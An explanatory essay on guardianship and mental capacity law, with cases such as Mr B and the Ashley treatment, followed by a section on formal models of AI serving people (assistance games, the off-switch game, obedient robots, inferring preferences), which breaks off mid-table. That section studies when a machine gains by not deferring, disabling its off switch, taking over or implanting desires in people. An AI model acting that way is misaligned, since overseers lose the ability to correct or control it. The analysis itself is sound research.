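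The other model comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law. The committee that monitors the convention interpreted this guarantee in *General comment No. 1* (2014), which distinguishes mental capacity, or skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, which includes the right to make decisions that the law will recognise. In the committee's view, everyone has full legal capacity, however poor their skills, so governments must abolish guardianship and replace it with supported decision-making, in which other people help someone reach and express their own decision. A supporter might explain a tenancy agreement in plain language, or go with the person to the bank.

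The committee also rejects the best interests standard for adults. If significant efforts fail to establish what someone wants, helpers should follow the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences, which is close to substituted judgement.

The two models often lead to the same decision. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia can't say where she wants to live, but spent fifty years by the sea and always refused to move inland. Under either model, that is a strong reason to find her a care home on the coast. Now suppose she says clearly, every day, that she wants to go back to her flat, where she would probably fall and die. Under the Act, a court could keep her in the care home after weighing her wishes against the danger. The committee would want supporters to make the flat as safe as possible, and it insists that safeguards respect people's right to take risks and make mistakes.

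The committee objects that capacity tests discriminate, because in practice only disabled people have to pass them, and that assessors presume they can tell what is going on inside someone's mind. The second objection has some force, since two psychiatrists can disagree about whether a patient is weighing the facts or only repeating them. But it is risky for the committee, because if an assessor can't tell whether the woman is weighing the danger of a fall, a supporter may be no better at telling what she would want when she can't say. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, complains that the committee gave little guidance on its new standard, and that people therefore treat the best interpretation as just the most accurate one. If accuracy isn't the only test, supporters will sometimes have to choose between interpretations on other grounds,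 and it will be hard to stop them from choosing the one they think is best for her.

### The law in 2026

England's Act is still in force, but in June 2026 the UK Supreme Court changed how judges treat the feelings of people who lack capacity and whose carers don't let them leave. If a care home deprives someone of their liberty, the law requires an independent assessment and gives the person a right to challenge the decision. In 2014, in a case called Cheshire West, the court had held that these protections applied to anyone who lacked capacity to agree to the arrangements, was under continuous supervision and control, and wasn't free to leave, even if they were happy there. One of the judges, Lady Hale, wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage". Applications for authorisation in England rose about tenfold within a year of that ruling.

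The UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) overruled that decision. Judges must now consider many factors, including how normal the person's home is and whether they object to living there. Someone without legal capacity can also give "valid consent" if they understand their living arrangements well enough to know and communicate whether they are happy with them. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) explains how this applies to a woman known as MIG, one of the people in the 2014 case, who lived happily with a foster mother. The court now thinks her contentment amounted to consent, and that she had never lost her liberty in the relevant sense.

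In one way this brings English law closer to the UN committee's view, because MIG's feelings about her home have legal force even though she would fail a capacity test. But three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. They have a point, because people who count as consenting lose the independent check. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made the same observation in a letter to the health secretary.

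The safeguards exist because of the case of HL, an autistic man who couldn't speak. In 1997 staff at Bournewood Hospital in Surrey admitted him after he became agitated at a day centre. They didn't formally detain him, because he was compliant and never tried to leave, but they sedated him and kept his carers from visiting, and he stayed for months. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that the hospital had deprived him of his liberty.

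The Supreme Court tried to guard against such cases. It said that nobody may infer consent when there is serious doubt about a person's feelings, and that compliance may count for less if the person is taking sedatives. The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), tells staff not to treat compliance as consent, and suggests several visits and conversations with family. This is good advice, but the people who run the home will often be the first to judge whether a resident is content. A quiet resident may be content or may have given up, and an understaffed care home has an obvious reason to prefer to think the resident is content.

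Ireland has moved further towards the UN model, but slowly. Its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which took effect in 2023, is replacing an old system in which the High Court made people "wards" and took over their affairs. Instead, people can have an assistant, a co-decision-maker who decides jointly with them, or, if nothing less will do, a representative who decides for them while following their will and preferences as far as practicable. Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* reports that the court had discharged 326 wards by the end of January 2026 and that 1,472 adults were still waiting:

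| Outcome for discharged wards | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found to have capacity | 35 | 11% |
| Given a co-decision-maker | 31 | 10% |
| Given a representative | 260 | 80% |

About one ward in five therefore no longer needed anyone to decide for them. That proportion could change, because the wards still waiting may have greater or lesser needs. But the other 80% still have someone else deciding for them, even under a law designed to avoid this.

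The Irish parliament then passed the *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) (Amendment) Act 2026* to let the court extend the deadline for reviewing some wards. In August, the government told the UN committee that it would keep its formal reservation to the convention, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when 'necessary', UN told* (2026). Irish judges are still working out what the new law requires. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports that the country's highest court sent a case back after finding that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles in appointing a representative for a young woman.

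Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 went further and abolished guardianship for disabled adults. In both countries, a judge can still appoint a supporter to speak for someone who can't express a will by any means, such as a person in a coma.

### A man who refused an amputation

In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), a hospital asked Peter Jackson, a judge in the Court of Protection, for permission to amputate the badly infected foot of a 73-year-old man who had refused the operation. A surgeon who had studied Mr B's medical records for the court expected him to die within a week or two unless the foot was amputated, and another doctor's "very approximate guess" was that he might live for about three years after the operation. Mr B had been seriously mentally ill since his twenties, and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary.

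Jackson agreed with the doctors that Mr B lacked capacity. Mr B thought his leg would recover with proper care if people let him use it, and he refused to discuss the risks. He had also told a lawyer's representative that the Lord didn't want him to lose his leg. Jackson therefore had to decide what was in Mr B's best interests.

The hospital argued that Mr B's wishes should count for very little, because they were closely connected to the illness that had taken away his capacity. The Official Solicitor, who represented him, disagreed about the weight of his wishes but still supported the operation by a very fine margin. An independent psychiatrist had come to the same view in his report, then said in evidence that he didn't know which way the balance fell, but felt more comfortable morally erring on the side of keeping Mr B alive.

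Jackson went to the hospital and talked with Mr B for over an hour. Mr B told him that he wasn't afraid of dying, that he didn't want to go into a nursing home, where his partner had died, and that he didn't want the operation even if he would die without it. He and his partner had been together for twenty years when his partner died in 2000. He had no next of kin, and nobody had visited him in hospital. Before going into hospital, he had lived alone in an upstairs flat, collected books, paintings, clocks and radios, and browsed the local charity shops. His care coordinator called him "fiercely independent".

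After an amputation he could never have gone back to that life. Staff would have had to sedate him to get him into surgery and keep him sedated afterwards, and he would probably have spent much of his remaining time in rehabilitation, believing that they had acted against God's wishes. Jackson wrote that "there is a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them", and refused permission.

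Mr B was wrong about his leg, and an error about medical facts is usually a good reason to overrule someone who lacks capacity. But his refusal didn't depend entirely on that mistake, since he said he would refuse even if it meant dying. The surgeon knew far more than Mr B did about infected bones, but not about how much Mr B valued his independence, and Jackson had to visit him to find that out.

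Jackson may still have been wrong. The surgeon testified that other patients had come to terms with losing a limb, and healthy people tend to underestimate how good life with a disability can be. Jackson accepted that Mr B might adapt, but he also had to consider the nursing home, the sedation and the short time Mr B had left, all of which made adaptation less likely in his case.

Jackson also rejected the idea that incapacity should automatically reduce the weight of someone's wishes. A capable adult could reasonably have refused the same operation, and he saw no reason to deny Mr B that outcome just because he was ill. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had proposed that a person's wishes should determine their best interests unless there was good reason to depart from them. Jackson thought this would only lead to arguments about what counted as a good reason. He was probably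 right, but the proposal would have required the hospital to give a good reason for overriding Mr B's wishes.

Under the UN committee's model Mr B would have won more quickly, because nobody would have needed to test his capacity or weigh his interests. The model is harder to accept in another case from the same year. A severely depressed woman with an infected leg had delusions about the hospital staff and believed she had the power to treat the wound herself. The judge authorised an amputation despite her strong objection. If she refused only because she thought she could heal herself, respecting her refusal and letting her die might not have given her what she wanted.

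### The Ashley treatment

Ashley, who was born near Seattle in 1997, has a severe brain condition of unknown cause. She can't walk, talk, sit up or roll over, and her doctors judged her mental abilities to be those of a three-month-old baby, so nobody could ask her what she wanted. In 2004, when she was six, surgeons removed her uterus and her breast buds, the tissue from which breasts grow. Doctors then gave her high doses of oestrogen for over two years to make her bones stop growing early. They expected her to reach about 4 feet 5 inches (135 cm), roughly a foot shorter than she would otherwise have been.

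Two of her doctors, Daniel Gunther and Douglas Diekema, published the case in 2006, and her parents explained their reasons online a few months later. They said they wanted to make Ashley more comfortable, not to make their own lives easier. If she stayed small, her family could keep lifting her by hand, so she could join them on outings, change position more often and get fewer pressure sores. Without a uterus she would never have menstrual cramps, and without breasts she would be more comfortable lying down and in the straps of her wheelchair. The parents also thought that a smaller body suited her mental age.

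Disabled activists were appalled. In "Modify the System, Not the Person", the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund argued that a family struggling to lift a growing daughter needs hoists, home carers and money, and that doctors shouldn't operate on a child to make up for a lack of them. Others pointed out that doctors had sterilised disabled people for decades while saying it was for their own good. McDonough and Taylor (2021), in *Disabling Intervention*, criticise the idea of a "mental age" for encouraging people to treat disabled adults as permanently unfinished, though they don't discuss Ashley.

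The philosopher Peter Singer replied that dignity means little to someone with the mind of a baby, and that the only question was what was good for Ashley. Keeping her small is the easiest part of the treatment to defend on those grounds, because being carried and held probably matters a great deal to her. The hysterectomy is harder to defend. Drugs can usually control cramps, and since Ashley could become pregnant only if someone raped her, removing her uterus would hide the abuse without preventing it. Her parents' fear that breasts would make her uncomfortable was a guess.

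Even the case for keeping Ashley small depends on the alternative. Her parents may have been right that she would have a better life small than full-grown with the same help. Their critics were comparing it with a life in which she was full-grown and had much more help, which her parents couldn't really choose for her.

Most relatives and doctors who decide for others lack time, information or affection, but Ashley's parents had cared for her every day for six years and plainly loved her. Yet other people with similar experience disagreed with them. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose adult daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, has criticised the treatment.

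The parents' right to decide is a separate matter. The hospital's ethics committee had approved the plan, but in 2007 a disability watchdog found that sterilising Ashley without a court order had been illegal, and the hospital agreed. A judge might have allowed the whole plan, but someone would have argued against the operations on Ashley's behalf. Doctors have since restricted other children's growth, but nobody has compared enough of them with similar untreated children to show whether treated children get fewer sores or go on more outings.

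### Comparing people with and without guardians

In 2019 Valerie Bradley and colleagues compared adults with and without guardians using data from National Core Indicators, a survey of adults who use disability services in most American states. Those without guardians were more likely to have a paid job in an ordinary workplace and to have had a say in where they lived and how they spent their days.

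Critics of guardianship often quote findings like these, but courts don't appoint guardians at random. People with guardians usually have more severe disabilities, which would make it harder for them to find work whoever made their decisions. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 adults have mild disabilities and half have severe ones. Guardianship has no effect on employment, and 30% of people with mild disabilities have jobs, compared with 5% of people with severe ones:

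| | Mild disability | Severe disability | Total with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 400 people, 120 with jobs | 100 people, 5 with jobs | 125 of 500 (25%) |
| Guardian | 100 people, 30 with jobs | 400 people, 20 with jobs | 50 of 500 (10%) |

People without guardians could be two and a half times as likely to work even if guardianship had no effect, because the people placed under it may already have been less likely to work. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar disabilities, but surveys don't record everything that leads a family to go to court. For example, a mother may apply for guardianship because her son keeps giving his wages to strangers, which a survey question about the severity of his disability wouldn't reveal.

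Comparing states might work better. The share of people with guardians varies far more from state to state than their disabilities are likely to, so many people must have guardians because of where they live. States also differ in wages and services, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would depend less on each family's reasons for seeking a guardian.

A guardian may directly take away a person's say over where they live, which makes this loss different from a lower chance of having a job. How bad it is for the person depends partly on the theory of well-being. For a hedonist, it depends on whether the person is less happy as a result. If running your own life is good for you in itself, losing the choice is bad even if the guardian chooses a nicer flat.

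Margaret Blenkner and colleagues tested protection in a randomized experiment with 164 older people in Cleveland, Ohio, who were living at home and struggling to look after themselves. One group received the usual local services. The other also got an experienced social worker who could arrange almost anything they needed, including a guardian. In 1971 the researchers reported that more people in the second group had moved into institutions and more had died, though the difference in deaths could have been chance. Other researchers later argued that this group had been frailer from the start, which can happen in a small trial even with random assignment. The social workers may not have hastened any deaths, but they apparently did not help people live longer.

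### Trials of supported decision-making

The evidence for supported decision-making is encouraging but thin. A pilot in South Australia between 2010 and 2012 set up support agreements for 26 people, and many of them told the evaluator they had become more confident. A pilot in Massachusetts followed nine people with intellectual disabilities who chose friends, relatives or carers to help them make decisions. The evaluators, Elizabeth Pell and Virginia Mulkern, reported that the participants were prouder and more confident, and found no sign that supporters had abused their position. A court ended one participant's guardianship.

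These pilots have their own selection problem. The participants were volunteers, and most already had someone they trusted, whereas people often get guardians because they have no one. Neither pilot had a comparison group, so we can't tell whether similar people would have gained confidence from the attention alone. And nine people are too few to show that abuse is rare. If one supporter in ten were dishonest, the chance that all nine participants had honest supporters would be about 39% (0.9^9).

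Stronger evidence comes from crisis planning by people with serious mental illnesses, which the UN committee regards as an important form of support. While they are well, they write down which treatments they would want and whom to call. Three groups of researchers randomly assigned patients either to make such a plan with help or to have ordinary care, then counted how many were hospitalized against their will. Claire Henderson and colleagues ran the first trial in England, Graham Thornicroft and colleagues ran a larger one there, and Aurélie Tinland and colleagues ran one in France, in which people who had recovered from mental illness helped patients write their plans.

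| Trial | Patients | Compulsory admissions with a plan | Compulsory admissions without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson, 2004 | 160 | 13% | 27% |
| Thornicroft, 2013 | 569 | 18% | 20% |
| Tinland, 2022 | 394 | 27% | 40% |

The largest trial found almost no difference. Interviews suggested that many of its psychiatrists had treated the planning meeting as another form to fill in, so the trial may show that plans have little effect when psychiatrists don't take them seriously. The French result suggests that planning can substantially reduce compulsion when the patient has a committed helper. In that trial, the helper had been through something similar and had no medical training. But fewer compulsory admissions are good for patients only if those who stayed out of hospital were safe. All these patients could also speak for themselves when they made their plans, so the trials don't show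 how to support someone like Ashley.

### Theft and rescue

In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress, reported hundreds of allegations of abuse by guardians over the previous twenty years. It examined 20 closed cases and found that guardians had stolen or otherwise improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people. Its investigators also applied to become guardians under false identities, some with very poor credit histories, and none of the state certification schemes they tested screened them out.

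April Parks, a professional guardian in Nevada, became the guardian of people she had never met, moved some of them out of their homes and charged them for her services. In 2013 she arrived at the house of Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple in Las Vegas, and told them they were moving into assisted living that day. She had obtained a court order without their knowledge. Parks later pleaded guilty to exploitation, theft and perjury in connection with her business, and in 2019 a judge sentenced her to at least 16 years in prison.

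Parks harmed the Norths because she had power over them, a financial reason to use it and a court that rarely checked, not because she misunderstood what was good for them. We can't tell from investigators' files how common guardians like her are, because most courts keep poor records and people under guardianship often can't complain. But the cases show that an official finding of incapacity can endanger someone as well as protect them.

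Deciding for someone can also rescue them. MIG, who was happy with her foster mother, had come from an abusive home with her sister, and they got away because a court made the decision instead of their family. The Vera Institute of Justice, which runs a non-profit guardianship service in New York, has reported that its staff often help clients leave nursing homes and return to their own homes. Vera was describing its own work and had no comparison group, but its clients moved in the opposite direction from those in Cleveland.

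Some people who resist compulsion later come to accept it. In 2009 Stefan Priebe and colleagues reported on patients admitted to English psychiatric hospitals against their will. Of those interviewed a year after admission, 40% thought it had been justified. In an earlier American study, about half of the patients who had said on arrival that they didn't need to be in hospital later said that they had needed it. However, they weren't grateful for having been coerced, and they hadn't changed their minds about how the hospital had treated them.

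If Priebe's patients are typical, a psychiatrist who expects a patient to thank her later is therefore wrong more often than not. But the patients who never came to agree with their admission may still have been better off in hospital, and some would otherwise have died.

### When the helper writes the message

Supporters can also replace someone's decision with their own, even without knowing it. In the 1970s Rosemary Crossley, an Australian teacher, began holding the hands or arms of people who couldn't speak so that they could point to letters. The method, called facilitated communication, reached the United States around 1990 and spread quickly among families and teachers of autistic people. Children thought to be profoundly disabled seemed to write poems, do algebra and tell their parents that they loved them.

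An easy way to test who is choosing the letters is to show the disabled person something the facilitator can't see and ask what it is. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues did this with 12 autistic people and nine facilitators at a centre in New York State. Sometimes both members of a pair saw the same picture, sometimes they saw different pictures, and sometimes the facilitator saw none. The pairs typed correct answers only when the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, they sometimes typed the name of the one the facilitator had seen.

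Other controlled tests gave the same result, including one that a court needed urgently. Betsy Wheaton, a teenager in Maine, appeared to have typed that her family was sexually abusing her, and the authorities had taken her from them. Howard Shane, a specialist in communication disorders, showed Betsy a key and her facilitator, Janyce Boynton, a cup. They typed "cup". Boynton was horrified, stopped using the method, and has since campaigned against it.

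Nobody has good reason to think most facilitators were lying. Many were devoted to the people they helped, and were shocked when they failed the tests. In 2003, Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed how easily people can mistake their own answers for someone else's. They asked students to sense tiny movements in another person's fingers and use them to answer yes-or-no questions on that person's behalf. The other person was working with the experimenters and couldn't hear the questions. The students still got about 87% of the easy ones right, and although they had supplied the answers themselves, they gave their partner a good share of the credit.

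Facilitators cared about the disabled person, believed in their intelligence and wanted them to be heard, as the UN committee asks of supporters. Many opponents of guardianship worry about helpers who ignore what disabled people want, but facilitators mistakenly attributed their own words to the people they were helping. Unlike someone whose wishes are ignored, Betsy couldn't object, because the messages seemed to come from her, and anyone who doubted them appeared to be insulting her.

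Many people who can't speak type without anyone touching them or use eye-tracking devices, and supporters can help them do so. Most people who receive decision-making support can say yes or no for themselves, so the failure of facilitated communication doesn't discredit supported decision-making in general. But the risk that supporters will mistake their own views for the person's is greater when someone communicates less clearly, and those are the people who rely most on a "best interpretation" of their will. Supporters can sometimes test themselves by asking questions whose answers others can check, as the researchers did with the man in the brain scanner. They asked him his name and where he was. Others couldn't check whether he was in pain, but his correct answers to the other questions gave them a reason to believe him.

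### How much of this is about intelligence

Courts look for guardians who are willing and seem honest, and usually appoint a relative, without selecting for intelligence. Assessors measure only the abilities of the person who may need a guardian. Parks and MIG's foster mother were both more capable than the people in their care, yet Parks robbed people and the foster mother gave MIG a home where she was happy. A more capable guardian can therefore treat someone very well or very badly, and much of the difference in these cases came from motives and oversight.

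Sometimes the people in charge have only assumed that they were more capable. For much of the twentieth century, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families and put them in institutions or with white families, and in some places a "Chief Protector" was the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child. Many officials said this was for the children's good, because they falsely believed that white people were a superior race and that Aboriginal parents couldn't raise children properly. *Bringing Them Home*, the 1997 report of a national inquiry, estimated that governments removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from about 1910 to 1970, and described widespread abuse. A 1994 survey found that adults whom officials had removed as children were no better educated than other Indigenous adults, were in worse health and had been arrested more often. The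 removals show how dangerous it is to let a group declare itself superior and act on that belief, but they aren't evidence of what happens when a more intelligent group takes charge of a less intelligent one, because this wasn't such a case.

A guardian far more intelligent than any human would avoid some of the mistakes described here. It could read every study of life after amputation, notice that a resident stopped complaining only after her medication changed, and test whether a message it attributed to her had come from itself. It could also steal more cleverly than Parks, if it wanted to, and a judge would find its accounts harder to check. The record of human guardians can't show which effect would be larger, because the gap in intelligence between guardians and judges has always been small.

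Researchers could learn more about the differences between human guardians by studying public guardians' offices. These offices often give a new case to whichever staff member has room, which is close to random assignment. Researchers could test each staff member's reasoning, record how long they had known the person under guardianship and how many others they were looking after, and see which of these best predicted whether the person was safe and content a year later.

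## Formal models and thought experiments about AI serving people

No guardian has yet been far more intelligent than the judge who supervises them. To study that case, computer scientists have devised simple games in which a machine serves a person, and philosophers have told stories about much larger gaps in ability. Researchers can use the games to calculate when a helper should defer, and the stories to examine whether "what the person would want" still means anything when the gap is enormous. Neither method can show how a real system would behave.

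### The assistance game

Giving a machine a goal is risky because people leave things out. If you reward a robot vacuum cleaner for every bit of dirt it picks up, its best plan is to dump the dirt back on the carpet and pick it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described a game in which nobody has to write the goal down. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

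The game has two players, a person and a machine. The person knows how much each outcome is worth to them, but the machine starts with only a set of probabilities about what those preferences might be. On each turn, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same score, equal to what the result was worth to the person, so the machine does well only if it finds out what the person wants. It learns the person's desires without adopting them. For example, if it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it makes coffee for them without wanting any itself.

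The person also has a reason to teach the machine. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items of stationery, and then a machine makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 52p and a staple at 48p, and the machine starts out not knowing which they prefer. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth £1.04. If they did that here, the machine would infer that they like paperclips and make 90, worth £46.80. If they make one of each instead, they lose 4p, but the machine can infer that they have no strong preference and make 50 of each, worth £50. This works only if the machine takes into account that the person may be choosing partly to inform it.

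Early versions of the game had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) increases the number to about 10^400, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant who work together repeatedly. Serving several people at once is harder, because they may try to mislead the machine. If it sets the office thermostat to the average of everyone's requests, someone who wants 20 degrees can ask for 26 to pull the average toward 20. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which people first show their preferences by choosing things for themselves. This discourages exaggeration, because people have to live with what they chose.

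### Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer

Suppose a machine has a plan that will turn out to be worth either +10 or −10 to you. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell you the plan and wait while you decide whether to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that if you always decide correctly, the machine can never do better than to wait, because you will allow a good plan and stop a bad one.

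How much it gains by waiting depends on how unsure it is and how often you are wrong:

| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for someone who never errs | Wait for someone who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2 | +6 | +4 |
| 95% | +9 | +9.5 | +7.5 |
| 100% | +10 | +10 | +8 |

In the first row, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for someone who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because they block the plan whenever it is bad. A person who errs 20% of the time approves a good plan with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so waiting for them is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4. With these numbers, the machine should stop deferring to this person when it is more than 80% sure that its plan is good.

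A machine is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the machine's reason to defer to an adult is also temporary, because adults make mistakes too, and the machine gains less by asking as it learns more about what they want. Its designers could program it to stay unsure, but a machine that ignores good evidence about your preferences is less useful to you, and the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from. The machine may also find another way to learn what it needs to know, in which case it could disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself.

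The game also assumes that you know everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the machine knows which system its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

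| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the machine always asks permission without saying which code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of +1. The average rises to +1.75 if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which could cause a crash. So a machine that shares all the user's goals, and serves a perfectly rational user, should still sometimes act without permission.

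In this example, the machine could tell the user which code it has. The user could then make the decision alone, and the average would rise to +2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. This supports the earlier suggestion that a very capable helper should explain the options instead of choosing between them. The result is less reassuring if the helper knows far more than it can explain. Giving the person only some of the missing information can backfire, since in some versions of the game the machine's best policy is then to defer less often.

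### When an obedient machine does better

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses past orders to estimate what the person wants and then does whatever best fits the estimate. The paper proves that if the second robot's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. The two do equally well only if the person never gives a mistaken order.

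The robot can serve a person's preferences better than the person can because it infers them from many orders instead of relying on one. Suppose you book a train every week and occasionally misread the timetable. After fifty bookings, the robot can tell that you want the earliest arrival, so when you ask for a train that gets in later, it can book the earlier one instead. The more mistakes you make, the more the robot can eventually help, but the longer it takes to learn what you want.

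Suppose you ask for the slow train because it stops in your sister's town. A helper that considers only price and arrival time will treat your order as a mistake and overrule you. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out things the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant things obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always followed orders. It is therefore safer for a helper to consider too many possible reasons for an order than too few.

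They also suggest a way to catch a bad model. The robot obeys for the first few rounds and records how often it would have disobeyed. A robot using their method should have almost no reason to disobey this early, when it knows little about the person. If it would have disobeyed often, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

A machine can also become impossible to correct because it misunderstands why people act. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that could become either a low shape or a tall one. The low shape needs a block at the side next. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose you want the low shape, but the robot starts out 70% sure that you want the tall one, and assumes that you build as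 if you were alone. You put a block at the side. The robot reasons that someone building the tall shape would do that half the time, so its probability for the low shape rises only to

(0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46

The robot therefore builds the tall shape. It would also have built the tall shape if you had put a block on top, so no move could have gotten you the low shape you wanted. The robot can avoid this by assuming that you choose your moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have put a block on top to make that obvious, so a block at the side must mean the low shape.

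The second robot is better for people who know how it interprets them. Someone who wants the tall shape but absent-mindedly starts at the side will get the wrong one, and a baby or a dog can't learn the robot's rules. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot is at least more responsive to what people do, even if its assumptions about them are wrong.

### How good the model has to be

An invented example shows how much depends on the helper's model of the person. Suppose that you choose rightly 80% of the time. A helper chooses rightly for you 90% of the time if its model of you is sound and 50% of the time if it isn't. If p is the probability that the model is sound, letting the helper overrule you whenever you disagree pays only if

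0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) > 0.8

This is true only when p is above 75%. Now suppose the helper is so intelligent that it never makes a mistake when its model is sound. It still needs

p + 0.5(1 − p) > 0.8

so p has to be above 60%. Perfect reasoning lowers the bar, but a helper that is only 55% likely to understand you should still let you decide.

Limiting the damage from a bad model helps more. If the first helper were right 70% of the time instead of 50% when its model was unsound, it could overrule you whenever p was above 50%. If it always noticed that its model was unsound and then obeyed you, it would never do worse than you would alone. Toddlers are different because even a small chance of a sound model is enough to justify overruling someone who chooses rightly only half the time.

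The example treats all mistakes as equally bad and gives no weight to your wish to decide for yourself. It also assumes that somebody knows p. A helper that has to estimate p may be overconfident if its model is bad, as relatives are when they predict which treatments a patient would choose.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

To correct your mistakes, a helper has to be able to tell them apart from your preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't do this from your behaviour alone. They describe a person as a combination of two things: a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the actions, and many different combinations produce exactly the same ones. Take the gym members who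 paid over $17 a visit when they could have paid $10. Here are four explanations of one of them:

- She wants to pay less, but is bad at predicting how often she will go.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants nothing at all, and her actions are automatic.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and gets every decision wrong.

Watching her for longer won't help, because each explanation can be made to fit everything she would do in any situation. Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, won't help either. The last three explanations need little more than a description of her behaviour. The first also has to specify which mistakes she makes and how large they are, and human mistakes are complicated. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for things after thinking about the last digits of their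 social security number, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even a sensible account of her can be turned into one that is about as simple but has her pursuing the opposite goal, by reversing both the wants and the planner.

The proof is consistent with people knowing what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, such as that people generally don't want to waste money. Designers could build some of these assumptions into a machine and let it infer the rest.

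A machine might also look at how someone reaches a decision. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat, and she appears to bet that she will win. If she wants the money, she may have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have four tens. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to lose to him, she may have judged from his confidence that he does. These opposite goals lead to the same bet through different reasoning. To use this method on a real person, someone would need to know what her brain processes mean.

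This proof is the most rigorous support for the weak reading of the argument about intelligence, because it applies to an observer of any ability. It also counts against the strong reading, since a few correct assumptions may be enough. People already rely on such assumptions about animals. When lame chickens ate more of the feed containing a painkiller, the researchers assumed that chickens dislike pain. That assumption is safe for chickens, but safe assumptions would be harder to find for a mind with nothing like our feelings.

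AI systems trained on human writing have probably picked up many of these assumptions, because people constantly write about who wanted what and who was being foolish. That should make the problem less serious in practice than in theory. But many people also wrongly assume that hardly anyone with a severe spinal cord injury is glad to be alive, and a system could pick that up too.

Even a machine that knew your preferences exactly might not leave you in charge. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if you sometimes act against your own preferences, a machine whose only aim is to satisfy them does better by taking over. It may also have an incentive to change what you want. Suppose it assigns a small probability to a desire it has implanted in you being what you really want. If that desire is very easy to satisfy and interferes with little else, implanting it could raise the machine's expected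 score. An advertiser does something similar by persuading you to want a product and then citing your purchase as proof that you wanted it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, it would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. The proposal applies the philosophers' idea of a better-informed self to everyone at once, so it faces the same doubts about whether such a self could exist.

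Yudkowsky's simplest case is persuasive. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B, so you give him box B. He would agree immediately if you explained. But Yudkowsky also allowed for wishes so far from a person's present ones that the person wouldn't understand them. Fred couldn't check those, and it is less clear in what sense they would still be his.

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, tries to imagine being on the receiving end of such a proposal. A superintelligence would have options that no human could think of, so no human can give examples of them. He therefore imagines that ants have somehow managed to make humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by the humans, each serving under different rules:

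| Memoir | What the humans do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, without studying the world | Ants die in large numbers, and the humans don't know what to do |
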